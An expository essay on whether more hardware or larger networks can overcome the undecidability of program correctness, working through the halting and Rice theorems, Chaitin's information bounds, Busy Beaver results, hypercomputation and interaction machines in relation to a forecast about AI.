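# Can more computing power and larger networks overcome the undecidability of program correctness?

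## The argument and the theorems it rests on

A computer program is correct when it does what a precise description requires of it on every input the description permits. For some classes of yes-or-no questions about programs, no single method answers every question in the class. Alan Turing proved the first such result about computing machines in 1936. Henry Gordon Rice, in his 1951 doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University, extended it to almost every question about what programs compute, including whether they are correct. Both results have short proofs, and nobody in the field disputes them.

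Some writers have built a forecast about artificial intelligence on these results. Companies have improved their AI systems largely through scale, which means more processors, memory, running time, model parameters, training data or connected machines, with no change in the kind of machine. If no program can tell in general whether programs are correct, the reasoning goes, and if no quantity of hardware alters that, then scale will never produce a general AI (a system that handles roughly the range of intellectual work that people do) on which anyone could rely. The argument has five numbered premises, the fifth being what the other four should establish:

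1. No program decides, for every program, whether it is correct.
2. Added hardware does not change this.
3. Added connections, between machines or inside a network, do not change it either.
4. Reliable general AI would need such a decider, or someone would have to certify the AI itself with one.
5. So scale alone cannot give reliable general AI.

Premises 1 to 3 concern computability, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do. Premise 4 is instead about what reliability requires. Reliability in the ordinary sense is a measured rate of success on a stated range of tasks, a notion that does not appear in the theorems. The forecast therefore depends mostly on premise 4.

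That premise also joins two claims with an "or". On one reading, the AI itself must do the deciding. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) contains a theorem that, roughly, a deterministic system that is accurate and trusted, in the paper's sense of those words, cannot reach human level at telling whether a particular program halts on a particular input. On the other reading, the AI is what is being inspected. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) both apply Rice's theorem to AI systems. Premise 1 needs an exact statement before anyone can judge either reading.

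### Programs, specifications and two kinds of correctness

*Not just a matter of time* (Wessen, 2016) reduces computation to an input, a program that operates on it, and the resulting output. The program is a set of rules for interpreting the input and responding to it. For example, a sorting program takes the list 3, 1, 2 and returns 1, 2, 3.

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. A specification for sorting requires that the output be in ascending order and that it contain exactly the items of the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns the empty list would count as a correct sorting program. A program is correct only relative to a specification, so a proof of correctness does not rule out errors in the specification itself.

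Computer scientists distinguish two strengths of correctness. A program is *partially correct* if every answer it returns is right. It is *totally correct* if, in addition, it always finishes and returns an answer. The following program has the first property and lacks the second:

```
EAGER_SORT(list):
    while some item is greater than or equal to the next item:
        swap those two items
    return list
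```

On the list 3, 1, 2, the program swaps twice and returns 1, 2, 3. On the list 2, 2, it keeps swapping the two equal items forever. Replacing "greater than or equal to" with "greater than" fixes this. Even without the fix, the program never returns a wrong answer, because whenever it stops, the items are in ascending order and none is missing. Partial correctness alone is seldom enough, since a program that loops forever on every input is partially correct relative to any specification.

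### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

Proving that no program can do something requires a definition of "program" that covers all of them. Turing defined a program as a machine with a tape of squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state the machine enters next, based on the machine's current internal state and the symbol under the head. For example, a machine that adds one to a number in tally notation needs only two rules and one working state. If the head reads a 1, it leaves the 1 in place and moves right. If it reads a blank, it writes a 1 and the machine halts. Started at the left end of 111, the machine leaves 1111 on the tape.

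In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) defined the complete configuration of such a machine at any moment as the number of the scanned square, the sequence of symbols on the tape and the internal state. A computation is a chain of complete configurations, each of which determines the next. The tape has no end, so the machine never runs out of room. Real computers have finite memory, and this difference matters later in the argument.

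A rule table is finite, so one can write it as a string of symbols on another machine's tape. Turing used this to construct a universal machine, which reads the description of any machine and imitates it. Programs can therefore take programs as input, which both compilers and the proof below depend on.

The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can compute. For example, the school method of adding numbers in columns, working from the right and carrying, can be written as a Turing machine's rule table. According to the thesis, so can every other method that a person or device could follow mechanically. The thesis is not a theorem, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion with no exact definition. The evidence for it is that Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, register machines, tag systems and every general-purpose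 programming language compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines, although their inventors started from different ideas.

The argument about AI relies on the Church–Turing thesis to apply a result about Turing machines to laptops and data centres. The thesis is largely undisputed for the machines people actually build, because a Turing machine can imitate a digital processor instruction by instruction. A trained neural network running on such processors is also a program that a Turing machine can imitate.

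### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

A *decider* for an infinite class of yes-or-no questions is a program that always finishes and gives the right answer to every question in the class. A class that has a decider is *decidable*. "Is the number n prime?" is decidable because a program can divide n by every smaller number from 2 upwards and check whether any division leaves no remainder. "Does program p halt on input x within 1,000 steps?" is also decidable, because a program can run p on x for 1,000 steps and check whether it has halted.

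Without the limit of 1,000 steps, one can still run p on x and wait. If p halts, the answer is yes. If p runs for ever, the wait never ends, and the observer never learns that p will not halt. A class of this kind is *semi-decidable*, meaning that some procedure confirms every yes case in finite time but may run for ever on a no case. Many no cases are easy to spot by other means, such as a program whose only instruction is to repeat itself, but the difficulty is in having one method that works for all of them.

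A class is decidable exactly when both its yes cases and its no cases are semi-decidable. If one procedure confirms every yes case and another confirms every no case, we can alternate between them one step at a time. One of them must eventually finish, and that one gives the answer.

### The halting theorem

The halting problem is the class of questions "does program p halt on input x?". The name came after the mathematics, and Martin Davis seems to have been the first to use it, in lectures in 1952. The theorem is that no decider for this class exists. To prove it, one supposes that a decider exists and derives a contradiction. Wessen does this with two programs called HALT and OPPOSITE.

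Suppose that HALT is a decider. It takes the text of any program p and any input x, always finishes, and returns "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if p runs for ever on x. With HALT available, anyone can write this:

```
OPPOSITE(p):
    if HALT(p, p) returns "yes":
        loop for ever
    else:
        stop
```

OPPOSITE takes the text of a program, uses HALT to predict what that program does when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. This leads to a contradiction in four steps.

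1. OPPOSITE is itself a program, so it has a text. Call the text o, and run OPPOSITE on o.
2. The first thing OPPOSITE does is to call HALT(o, o), which by assumption finishes and returns a correct prediction of whether OPPOSITE halts on o.
3. If the prediction is "yes", OPPOSITE loops for ever, and the prediction was wrong.
4. If the prediction is "no", OPPOSITE stops, and the prediction was wrong again.

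HALT therefore gives a wrong answer about the pair (o, o), which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so no such program exists. No procedure can confirm every case of running forever either. If one did, we could alternate it with running the program and waiting, which confirms every case of halting, and so decide every case.

The proof does not depend on how HALT works internally, but it does assume that HALT always answers "yes" or "no". The contradiction does not arise for a program that sometimes returns "unknown", and the theorem allows such a program to be correct whenever it answers "yes" or "no".

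Turing's own problem was slightly different. His machines were meant to print the digits of a number forever. He called a machine circular if it writes only finitely many digits, and circle-free otherwise. He supposed that some machine could tell the two kinds apart and used it to build a second machine, H, which goes through all machine descriptions in order, discards the circular ones, and copies the first digit of the first circle-free machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. Eventually H reaches its own description. To find the digit to copy there, it must simulate itself up to that same point, where the simulation has to start another simulation, and the digit never appears. H is therefore circular, although it was constructed to be circle-free, so the supposed machine cannot exist.

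The hard cases include programs that look ordinary, not just the trick program used in both versions of the argument. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to tell whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. A simple program can try all combinations of whole numbers in turn and stop when one of them solves a given equation. It halts if and only if a solution exists, so a decider for halting would provide the method Hilbert asked for, which is impossible. These search programs contain no reference to themselves or to any checker. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) derives the undecidability of halting from Hilbert's problem in this way, and verifies the derivation in Rocq, a system for checking formal proofs by machine.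 The argument still depends indirectly on self-reference, because the usual proof of Matiyasevich's result relies on an earlier diagonal argument of Turing's kind.

### Rice's theorem

Halting is one question about behaviour. Correctness comes in as many varieties as there are specifications, and Rice's theorem covers them together.

Let φ_p be the function that program p computes, so that φ_p(x) is the output of p on x if p halts on x, and is undefined if p runs forever. A *semantic property* depends only on φ_p, so two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it. "Returns 0 on every input" is semantic, but "contains an if-statement" and "halts on input 5 within 1,000 steps" are not, because programs with different text or different speeds can compute the same function. A property is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks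 it.

**Rice's theorem.** For every non-trivial semantic property P, the class of questions "does program p have P?" is undecidable.

The theorem would be false if either condition were dropped. Without "semantic", it would cover whether a program contains an if-statement, which a text search can decide. Without "non-trivial", it would cover whether a program is a decider for halting. That question is semantic, but it is decidable because the answer is always no.

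The proof is a *reduction*: it shows that a decider for P would yield a decider for halting. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* has it in this standard form in an appendix. Suppose that DECIDE_P is a decider for P. Consider first the program that loops for ever on every input, and assume that it lacks P. (If it has P, work with the property "lacks P" instead; a decider for one becomes a decider for the other by exchanging "yes" and "no".) Since P is non-trivial, some program Q has P. Now take any program a and any input i, and write a new program:

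```
T(y):
    run a on i
    return Q(y)
```

T finishes running a on i before it uses its own input y. If a halts on i, T then behaves exactly like Q on every y, so it computes the same function as Q and has P. If a runs for ever on i, T never reaches its second line, whatever y is. It then computes the same function as the program that always loops, and so lacks P. Hence T has P if and only if a halts on i.

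This gives a decider for halting, which writes down the text of T from a and i, passes it to DECIDE_P, and returns the answer. The decider never runs T. Writing the text takes a moment, and by assumption DECIDE_P always finishes, so the decider always finishes too. By the halting theorem, no such decider can exist, so DECIDE_P cannot exist either.

Premise 1 follows quickly. If a specification constrains only inputs and outputs, and some programs meet it while others don't, then meeting it is a non-trivial semantic property, so no algorithm can decide which programs meet the specification. A universal checker that accepted any program and any specification would have to decide this, so no universal checker exists either. Real specifications usually satisfy the condition that some program meets them, because people seldom order software they know to be impossible.

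*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends that teachers follow the proof with a class discussion of which current systems make claims that, taken at face value, would require deciding a non-trivial semantic property of arbitrary programs. The paper says that the guarantees of verification systems can never be total, and that any deployment that treats them as total makes a false claim. This is right about a tool whose vendor promises a correct verdict on any program, but a proof that one specific program meets its specification on all inputs can give a total guarantee, and Rice's theorem does not rule it out.

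### "Does this program sort every list?"

Every programmer knows how to sort a list, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly. This follows from Rice's theorem, since some programs sort every list and some do not. Two direct constructions give more information. Let a be any program and i any input, as before.

```
SORT_AFTER(list):
    run a on i
    return the list in ascending order
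```

SORT_AFTER sorts every list if a halts on i, and sorts none if a runs for ever. A decider for "does this program sort every list?" would therefore decide halting. The second construction uses the length of the list as a clock:

```
SORT_UNTIL(list):
    run a on i for as many steps as the list has items
    if a has halted by then:
        return the empty list
    else:
        return the list in ascending order
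```

If program a runs forever on input i, SORT_UNTIL sorts every list correctly. If a halts on i after a billion steps, SORT_UNTIL sorts every list of fewer than a billion items but gives a wrong answer on every longer one. A tester who tried only shorter lists would find no errors.

Together the two programs show that neither the class of totally correct sorting programs nor its complement is semi-decidable. A procedure that confirmed every totally correct sorting program would confirm, through SORT_UNTIL, every case in which a runs for ever, and no procedure can do that. A procedure that confirmed every program that fails to sort would do the same through SORT_AFTER. Partial correctness is violated only by a wrong answer, and wrong answers can always be found in principle. One can run the program on all lists of whole numbers at once, a few steps on each in rotation, and compare each output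 with its input. If the program ever returns a wrong answer, this search will find it. Otherwise the search goes on for ever, and no general procedure can confirm the absence of wrong answers in every program that is free of them.

Particular sorting programs can still be proved totally correct, as textbooks do for merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. The undecidable problem is determining correctness for all possible programs, including every version of SORT_AFTER and SORT_UNTIL that can be made by choosing a and i.

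### The link to Gödel's incompleteness theorem

Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that has mechanically checkable proofs and is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither provable nor refutable. A slightly weaker version, which assumes that the system proves only true statements, follows from the halting theorem. (Gödel's theorem in its standard modern form assumes only that the system never contradicts itself.) Suppose that such a system settled every statement of the form "program a halts on input i". Then a program could list the system's proofs in order of length and check each one until it found a proof that a halts on i or a proof that it does not. It would always find one, so it would decide halting, which the halting theorem shows no program can do. The system must therefore leave at least one of these statements unsettled.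 That statement must concern a program that runs for ever, because if a program halts, the record of its finitely many steps is a proof that it does. Logicians sometimes call the unsettled statement "undecidable" as well, which has caused confusion. *Independent* is clearer. A statement is independent only relative to a particular formal system, and one that is independent of one system may have a short proof in a stronger one.

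### The order of the quantifiers

Premise 1 contains two quantifiers, an "every" and a "some", and their order matters. Say that a checker fails on a program if it gives the wrong answer about that program or no answer at all. What Turing and Rice proved has the form

for every checker C, there is a program p such that C fails on p.

It is easy to hear this as the much stronger

there is a program p such that every checker C fails on p.

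The second statement is false, as two simple checkers show. One returns "correct" for every program, and the other always returns "incorrect". Any given program either meets its specification or does not, so one of the two is right about it. Neither checker is useful in general, and nobody may know which is right in a particular case, but the theorem concerns only whether a checker that returns the right answers exists. Such a checker also exists for any finite collection of programs, however large, because some finite table lists the right answers for all of them.

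The halting proof builds OPPOSITE from the checker HALT, so a different checker has a different opposite. If a checker fails on its own opposite, its programmer can add the right answer for that program to a list of exceptions. But this creates a new checker, which fails on its own new opposite. Repeating the process never produces a perfect checker or a program that defeats every checker.

The theorems show that every checker fails on some programs. They do not identify a specific program, such as a train's braking controller, whose correctness no method can determine, though the phrase "no program can check correctness" may suggest this. They also do not settle whether anyone needs to check the programs on which a given checker fails.

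Single hard cases do exist, and a well-known one shows how they differ from undecidability. A number is perfect if its divisors, leaving out the number itself, add up to it: 6 is 1 + 2 + 3, and 28 is 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. Every perfect number so far discovered is even. This program looks for an odd one:

```
FIND_ODD_PERFECT():
    n = 1
    while the divisors of n below n do not add up to n:
        n = n + 2
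    return n
```

Suppose the specification is "return the smallest odd perfect number". The program is partially correct, as its text shows, because it tests odd numbers in ascending order and returns only one that passes. It is totally correct if and only if an odd perfect number exists. That question is more than 2,000 years old, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Open a New Front on an Ancient Number Problem*.

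Running the program will not help much. *Certified Minimal-Prime Branch Closures for Odd Perfect Numbers* (Mantovanelli, 2026) recounts Pascal Ochem and Michaël Rao's proof that any odd perfect number exceeds 10^1500, which means the loop must reject some 5 × 10^1499 candidates before it could stop. Progress has come from proofs about the numbers rather than from running the search. Leonhard Euler showed that exactly one prime occurs to an odd power in any odd perfect number, and Pace Nielsen showed that there are at least nine distinct prime factors. Relying on a set of computer-checked certificates, Mantovanelli excludes odd perfect numbers whose smallest prime factor is 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17. The cases where the smallest is 3, or 19 or above, remain open.

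Whether FIND_ODD_PERFECT halts is only an open question. It has one answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" already answers it correctly, but nobody has proved which. A proof might be found next year, or the statement that it halts might turn out to be independent of the axioms mathematicians normally use, but the halting theorem gives no reason to expect either. A program that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem was in the same position until Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem, published in 1995, established that the program runs for ever.

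## What more hardware changes and what it does not

On a processor a million times faster, FIND_ODD_PERFECT would reject candidates a million times faster, but it would still run for ever if no odd perfect number exists. Premise 2 of the argument about AI generalises this to the claim that no added hardware yields a decider for halting or for correctness. For machines with unlimited memory, one can prove the premise separately for each kind of hardware that engineers build, always by simulation. If a single Turing machine can compute whatever a larger device would output, then a decider on the larger device would give a decider on the Turing machine, which is impossible by the halting theorem.

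### Many processors, and faster ones

A single machine can imitate a thousand processors that share one memory by keeping a record of each processor's state and carrying out one step for each in turn, round after round. After t rounds, its record matches what the thousand processors would have produced after t steps. This takes at least 1,000 × t steps, plus the time needed to find the right places in the record. The method also works when processors start up further processors, because only finitely many are running after any finite number of steps.

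The same simulation limits how much time parallel hardware can save. A thousand processors finish at most about a thousand times sooner than one comparable processor doing their work in turn, and they save less when one step depends on the result of another. A search for odd perfect numbers is easy to split, since each processor can take its own range of candidates, but running one program for a billion steps is usually hard to split because each step starts from the configuration the previous step left. A faster processor divides every running time by the same constant, so one that is a million times faster cuts a thousand-year computation to under nine hours. A computation that never halts on the slower processor still never halts on the faster one.

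### Coin tosses and qubits

Many practical algorithms make random choices. A randomised machine has *bounded error* on a class of yes-or-no questions if it answers every question in the class correctly with probability at least 2/3. Running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes the probability of error as small as one likes. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro showed that any class a randomised machine can answer with bounded error is decidable, meaning that a machine that makes no random choices can also answer every question in it correctly.

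Suppose that a machine tosses one fair coin at each step and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3. After n steps there are 2^n possible sequences of heads and tails, each with probability 1/2^n. An ordinary machine can go through all of them for n = 1, then n = 2, and so on. For each n, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences that have led to "yes" and, separately, of those that have led to "no". It stops when one of the totals exceeds 1/2. The total for the right answer approaches a limit of at least 2/3, so it passes 1/2 after finitely many steps, while the total for the wrong answer never exceeds 1/3. The ordinary machine therefore always finishes with the right answer, but it can take far longer, since 50 tosses already give about 10^15 sequences.

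*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) applies undecidability to filters on language model output. If a model can produce any string, and the set of forbidden strings is undecidable, then for every randomised filter there is some output that it misjudges with probability at least one half.

The proof assumes that the coin is fair, or at least that a program can compute its bias. A coin whose bias encoded the answers to the halting problem would help, because enough tosses would reveal the digits of the bias one by one, but the help would come from information already in the coin.

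With a small change, the argument also covers quantum computers. The state of n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, is a list of 2^n complex numbers, and each operation turns this list into another by multiplication and addition. An ordinary machine can store the list to any precision it needs, calculate the probability of each possible result, and then proceed as with the coins. This is impractical for a large quantum computer, since 300 qubits already require more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

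Quantum hardware may save an enormous amount of time on some problems. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors a number in a time that grows only polynomially with its number of digits, and no known method for ordinary computers comes close. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm performs an unstructured search in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps. Applied to the 5 × 10^1499 or so candidates below the proven bound for odd perfect numbers, it would still need about 10^750 steps, and it would leave the infinitely many numbers above the bound unchecked.

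### Where size does help

A longer program can settle more cases than a shorter one, though these simulations don't show this because they all concern machines. In *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, Chaitin (1974) worked out how much longer the program has to be.

Fix a programming language in which programs are strings of bits that take no input. There is one program of length 0, there are two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on up to 1,024 of length 10, which makes 2,047 programs of at most 10 bits. Some number h of them halt. Since h lies between 0 and 2,047, it has 2,048 possible values, and 2,048 is 2^11, so 11 bits are enough to write it down. With the right h, the following program settles all 2,047 cases:

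```
SETTLE(h):
    run all 2,047 programs in rotation, one step of each at a time
    wait until h of them have halted
    report these h as halting and all the others as running for ever
```

The wait for h programs to halt ends, because h of them do halt. The remaining programs never halt, or the total would exceed h. A table of the answers would take 2,047 bits, one for each program, but the count holds the same information in 11 bits. Calude (2013), in *The Halting Problem*, states the general rule that N halting questions contain only about log2 N bits of mathematical information.

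If the number supplied for h is too small, SETTLE stops early and wrongly reports that some slow program runs for ever. Anyone who keeps running the programs will eventually see that program halt and discover the mistake. If the number is too large, SETTLE waits for ever for a program that never halts, and running it longer never shows that the number was wrong. For the same reason, nobody can find h just by watching the programs run. The count of halted programs rises to h and stays there, but nothing marks its last increase.

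Chaitin also proved a converse, that a program that settles halting for all programs of up to N bits must itself be about N bits long. Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* has a short version of the argument. Suppose that D is such a program, and build another one around it:

```
P:
    use D to find which programs of up to N bits halt
    run each of those and collect the outputs
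    print the smallest positive whole number that is not among them
```

P halts, and no program of up to N bits that halts has the same output. So P must be longer than N bits. But P consists only of D, a fixed text of c bits, and the number N, which takes roughly log2 N bits to write. D must therefore be longer than N − log2 N − c bits. For N = 1,000,000, the logarithm is only about 20. Chaitin's own proof removes the logarithm, so the number of bits necessary and the number sufficient differ by at most a constant that depends on the programming language.

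"Size" in this result means the length of the program, including any data stored with it. Extra processors do not increase this length. Extra memory makes room for a program of a million bits, but the program helps only if they are the right bits, and no program can compute the right ones for every N. If one could, we could combine it with SETTLE to decide halting. A larger machine can thus settle more cases if something other than computation supplies the bits. Theorists call such bits *advice*.

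The parameters of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts, also count as program text, and a network with a trillion of them can hold many bits. But training is a computation, so anyone with the training program, the training data and the record of random choices could recompute every parameter. The trained network therefore contains hardly more information, in Chaitin's sense, than those three together, and adding parameters alone adds only room for information. More data could add relevant bits, for instance if it included new mathematical proofs.

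Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a program halts if coin tosses choose its bits, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. Its first N binary digits are enough to determine which programs of up to N bits halt, and for small N they can be computed. Calude describes a simulation, with a mathematical proof of its correctness, that determined whether each program of up to 80 bits in one small language halts and gave the first 40 digits of Ω. In the same language, a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, takes 2,745 bits. The first 2,745 digits of Ω, which would fit in 344 bytes, therefore determine whether the hypothesis is true.

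Even with the right digits, SETTLE has to run until the slowest halting program stops, and no computable function of N bounds how long that takes.

### The Busy Beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined the *Busy Beaver number* S(n), the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes before halting, if it starts on a tape filled with zeros. Anyone who knows S(n) can determine whether any such machine halts by running it for S(n) steps. If it has not halted by then, it never will. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no program can compute S(n) for all n, though people can still prove individual values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

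In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Showing that this was the maximum required a proof that every five-state machine that runs longer never halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration called bbchallenge proved this between 2022 and 2024. There are 16,679,880,978,201 ways to fill in the rule table of a five-state machine. After the collaboration discarded machines that differ from another only in the names of their states or in rules that the machine never reaches, 181,385,789 remained.

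The collaboration ran these through a series of checking programs. Each program returned "halts", "never halts" or "unknown", and the machines it marked "unknown" went on to the next. Most of the programs tried to prove that a machine never halts by finding a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. Thirteen machines were still "unknown" after every program and needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the pattern by running the machine step by step.

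The collaborators wrote the entire proof in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, which checked both the list of machines and the reasoning about each. In July 2026, contributors finished translating the proof into a second proof assistant, Lean, according to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026). Marcelo Fornet used the AI system Claude for most of the translation.

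The work needed only modest hardware, and the two years went into finding the methods. Checking the proof initially took about 13 hours on a standard laptop, and later took 45 minutes on 13 processor cores with a faster version of Coq's computing engine.

The six-state case is harder, partly because some six-state machines halt only after far too many steps for anyone to simulate one by one. In June 2025, a contributor with the username mxdys discovered the record holder, which runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of exponents, 2^2^2^…, whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, in a version with figures for 30 October 2026, still lists this machine as the champion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarks in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the Busy Beaver function jumps from the millions at five states to beyond anything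 in observable reality at six.

Others appear never to halt, but nobody knows how to prove it. The best-known is Antihydra, which in effect computes a sequence of whole numbers starting at 8. If the current number x is even, the next is 3x/2, and if x is odd, the next is (3x − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that if odd and even numbers came up like heads and tails, the odds of this still happening would be about 1 in 10^224394395. This estimate is not a proof, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which also involves repeatedly applying a simple rule to odd and even numbers and has remained unsettled for decades. To prove the value of S(6), someone must determine whether Antihydra and every machine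 like it halts.

Even so, the list of unsettled six-state machines has shrunk quickly. BusyBeaverWiki keeps a dated record, from which these figures come:

| Date | Unsettled six-state machines |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | 1,458,704 |
| 13 May 2024 | 35,788 |
| 8 November 2024 | 4,408 |
| 14 November 2025 | 1,534 |
| 31 August 2026 | 999 |
| 30 October 2026 | 608 |

Since June 2024 the lists have left out some machines whose answer follows from another machine's. If they were included, the latest figure would be 1,303.

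In a rough comparison, a new method also solved more machines than extra computing did. One contributor reran an existing program with larger settings on a list of 2,728 unsettled machines and solved 11. A new method by mxdys solved 113 of a later list of 1,534 when it was first applied. The two lists differ, so this is not a controlled experiment, but it agrees with the five-state case, where new methods mattered more than processor time.

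AI systems now contribute too. The September 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* attributes much of that month's progress on six-state machines to AI solvers. For machines with two states and five symbols, contributors used GPT-6 and the theorem prover Aristotle to produce Lean proofs for 22 unsettled cases. By 3 November, mxdys had confirmed the results in Rocq, which left 37 cases open. Scaled-up AI has therefore settled individual halting questions that people had not, which the halting theorem does not rule out.

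Blanchard and colleagues predict, with some irony, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). The record of such predictions is poor. Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present" in 1963, and Allen Brady published its solution in 1983. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value, which has since been proved. But Antihydra, a six-state machine, was unknown then, and recent progress on other machines has not settled whether it halts.

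The usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether some machines with many more states halt. A Turing machine can search all proofs from the ZF axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics, and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Blanchard and colleagues cite a version with 748 states. A computer searching for a ZF proof of the value of S(748) would therefore never find one, however fast it ran. The September newsletter also records an as yet unverified claim of a machine with only 256 states whose halting is independent of ZFC (ZF with one more axiom).

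Chaitin's bound predicts obstacles of this sort. He treats a set of axioms as a program whose output is its theorems. If the axioms take n bits and prove nothing false about halting, there is a program of at most n + c bits, where c is a constant, whose halting they cannot settle. A mathematician can add an axiom to settle that case, but the longer set of axioms leaves some other program unsettled. Chaitin thought mathematicians should be about as willing to add axioms as physicists are to adopt new laws.

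### Machines that complete infinitely many steps

Simulation covers every device that delivers its answer after finitely many steps. It would not cover a device that completed infinitely many steps in a finite time. Norton points out in *Paradoxes of Impossibility* that the obstacle to building such a device is physical, since the idea involves no contradiction.

The simplest design is a computer that keeps accelerating. Its first step takes one second, its second half a second, its third a quarter, and so on, so it completes all its steps within two seconds. To find out whether program p halts on input x, the computer runs p on x and switches on a lamp if p halts. If the lamp is still dark after two seconds, p never halts on x.

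A second design uses the curvature of spacetime instead of a faster computer. In a *Malament–Hogarth spacetime*, a computer can travel along a path on which infinite time passes for it, while an observer elsewhere can receive all its signals within a finite time of their own. To test Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, the computer could check each such number in turn and signal if one failed. An observer who had received no signal by the end of that finite time would know that the conjecture was true.

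After 144 halvings, a step of the accelerating computer would have to be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, and no tested theory describes events on that scale. In quantum mechanics, the maximum number of distinct operations a system can perform per second is proportional to its energy, so ever-shorter steps would require unlimited energy.

The spacetime version needs a computer that never breaks down and never runs out of memory or fuel. One candidate setting is a rotating black hole, where the computer stays outside while the observer falls in. As the observer approaches the inner horizon, signals from outside arrive at ever higher frequency and energy. Many physicists expect this radiation to destroy the region where the observer would wait for the answer.

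Logicians argue that a device could answer a million halting questions correctly without deciding halting in general, since a finite table with a million entries could do the same. If the device reported that a program runs forever and no mathematician could prove this, an observer could trust the report only as far as they trusted the physical theory behind the device.

A working device of this kind would also be unable to solve the halting problem for devices like itself. Calude discusses *inductive programs*, which may give a result after an infinitely long computation. One inductive program can solve the halting problem for all ordinary programs, but none can solve it for all inductive programs.

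## Whether networks compute more than single machines

Premise 3 of the argument about AI is that adding connections, between machines or inside a neural network, does not produce a decider either. A single machine can simulate a fixed network of ordinary computers round by round, just as it simulates many processors, if it also keeps a list of the messages in transit. In each round, it also delivers the messages that are due and adds new ones to the list. The method still works when computers join or leave by rules that the network itself computes, and it covers groups of programs that vote on an answer or supervise one another.

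On a real network, nobody knows in advance how long a message will take. But a decider has to give the right answer whatever the delays are, so the single machine can simulate the case in which every message arrives one step after it is sent.

Unpredictable delays allow behaviour that the standard models exclude. Suppose a network guarantees delivery but sets no time limit, and a computer sends itself a "stop" message and counts upwards until the message arrives. The computer always halts, and it can return any whole number. A Turing machine that picks between finitely many options at each step cannot match this, because a machine that halts whatever it picks has only finitely many possible results. Hewitt (1994), in *actors vs church thesis*, wrote that researchers on message passing had been publishing results against Church's thesis for two decades. But the count depends only on the delays,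 so it does not show whether a program halts.

### Input that arrives during the computation

The best-known case for the opposite view is *Why Interaction Is More Powerful than Algorithms* (1997), by the computer scientist Peter Wegner. Wegner conceded that parallel and distributed computing is algorithmic as long as nothing enters from outside. His claim was about systems that exchange messages with an environment they do not control. A Turing machine receives all its input before it starts. An *interaction machine* is a Turing machine with added input and output actions, so its input arrives while it runs. No finite tape can hold that input in advance, because the environment can always add to it. *Interactive foundations of computing* (1998) says this argument makes it "surprisingly easy to prove" that interactive systems have richer behaviour than algorithms.

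The simplest interaction machine only repeats what it receives:

```
ECHO:
    repeat for ever:
        read a message
        send the same message
```

Wegner pointed out that someone who knows nothing about chess can use this method to win half the games against two masters at once, by playing White on one board and Black on the other and copying each master's moves to the other board. He held that even ECHO has richer behaviour than a Turing machine, because it can reproduce any intelligence in its environment.

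In this example, the masters supply all the chess moves. At any moment, an interaction machine's output is a computable function of the inputs it has received so far, so a Turing machine with the same inputs on its tape would produce the same output. If the environment is another computer, the two form a fixed network, which can't decide any problem that a single machine can't. ECHO could answer every halting question only if whatever it was connected to could already answer them.

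Prasse and Rittgen (1998) made the same objection in *Why Church's thesis still holds*. They replied to Wegner that interaction machines compute no function that Turing machines cannot, and that he was using "computability" in a sense markedly different from the classical one. In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, Aaronson calls the claim a simple misunderstanding, since a Turing machine with a toaster attached would also do something that no plain Turing machine does.

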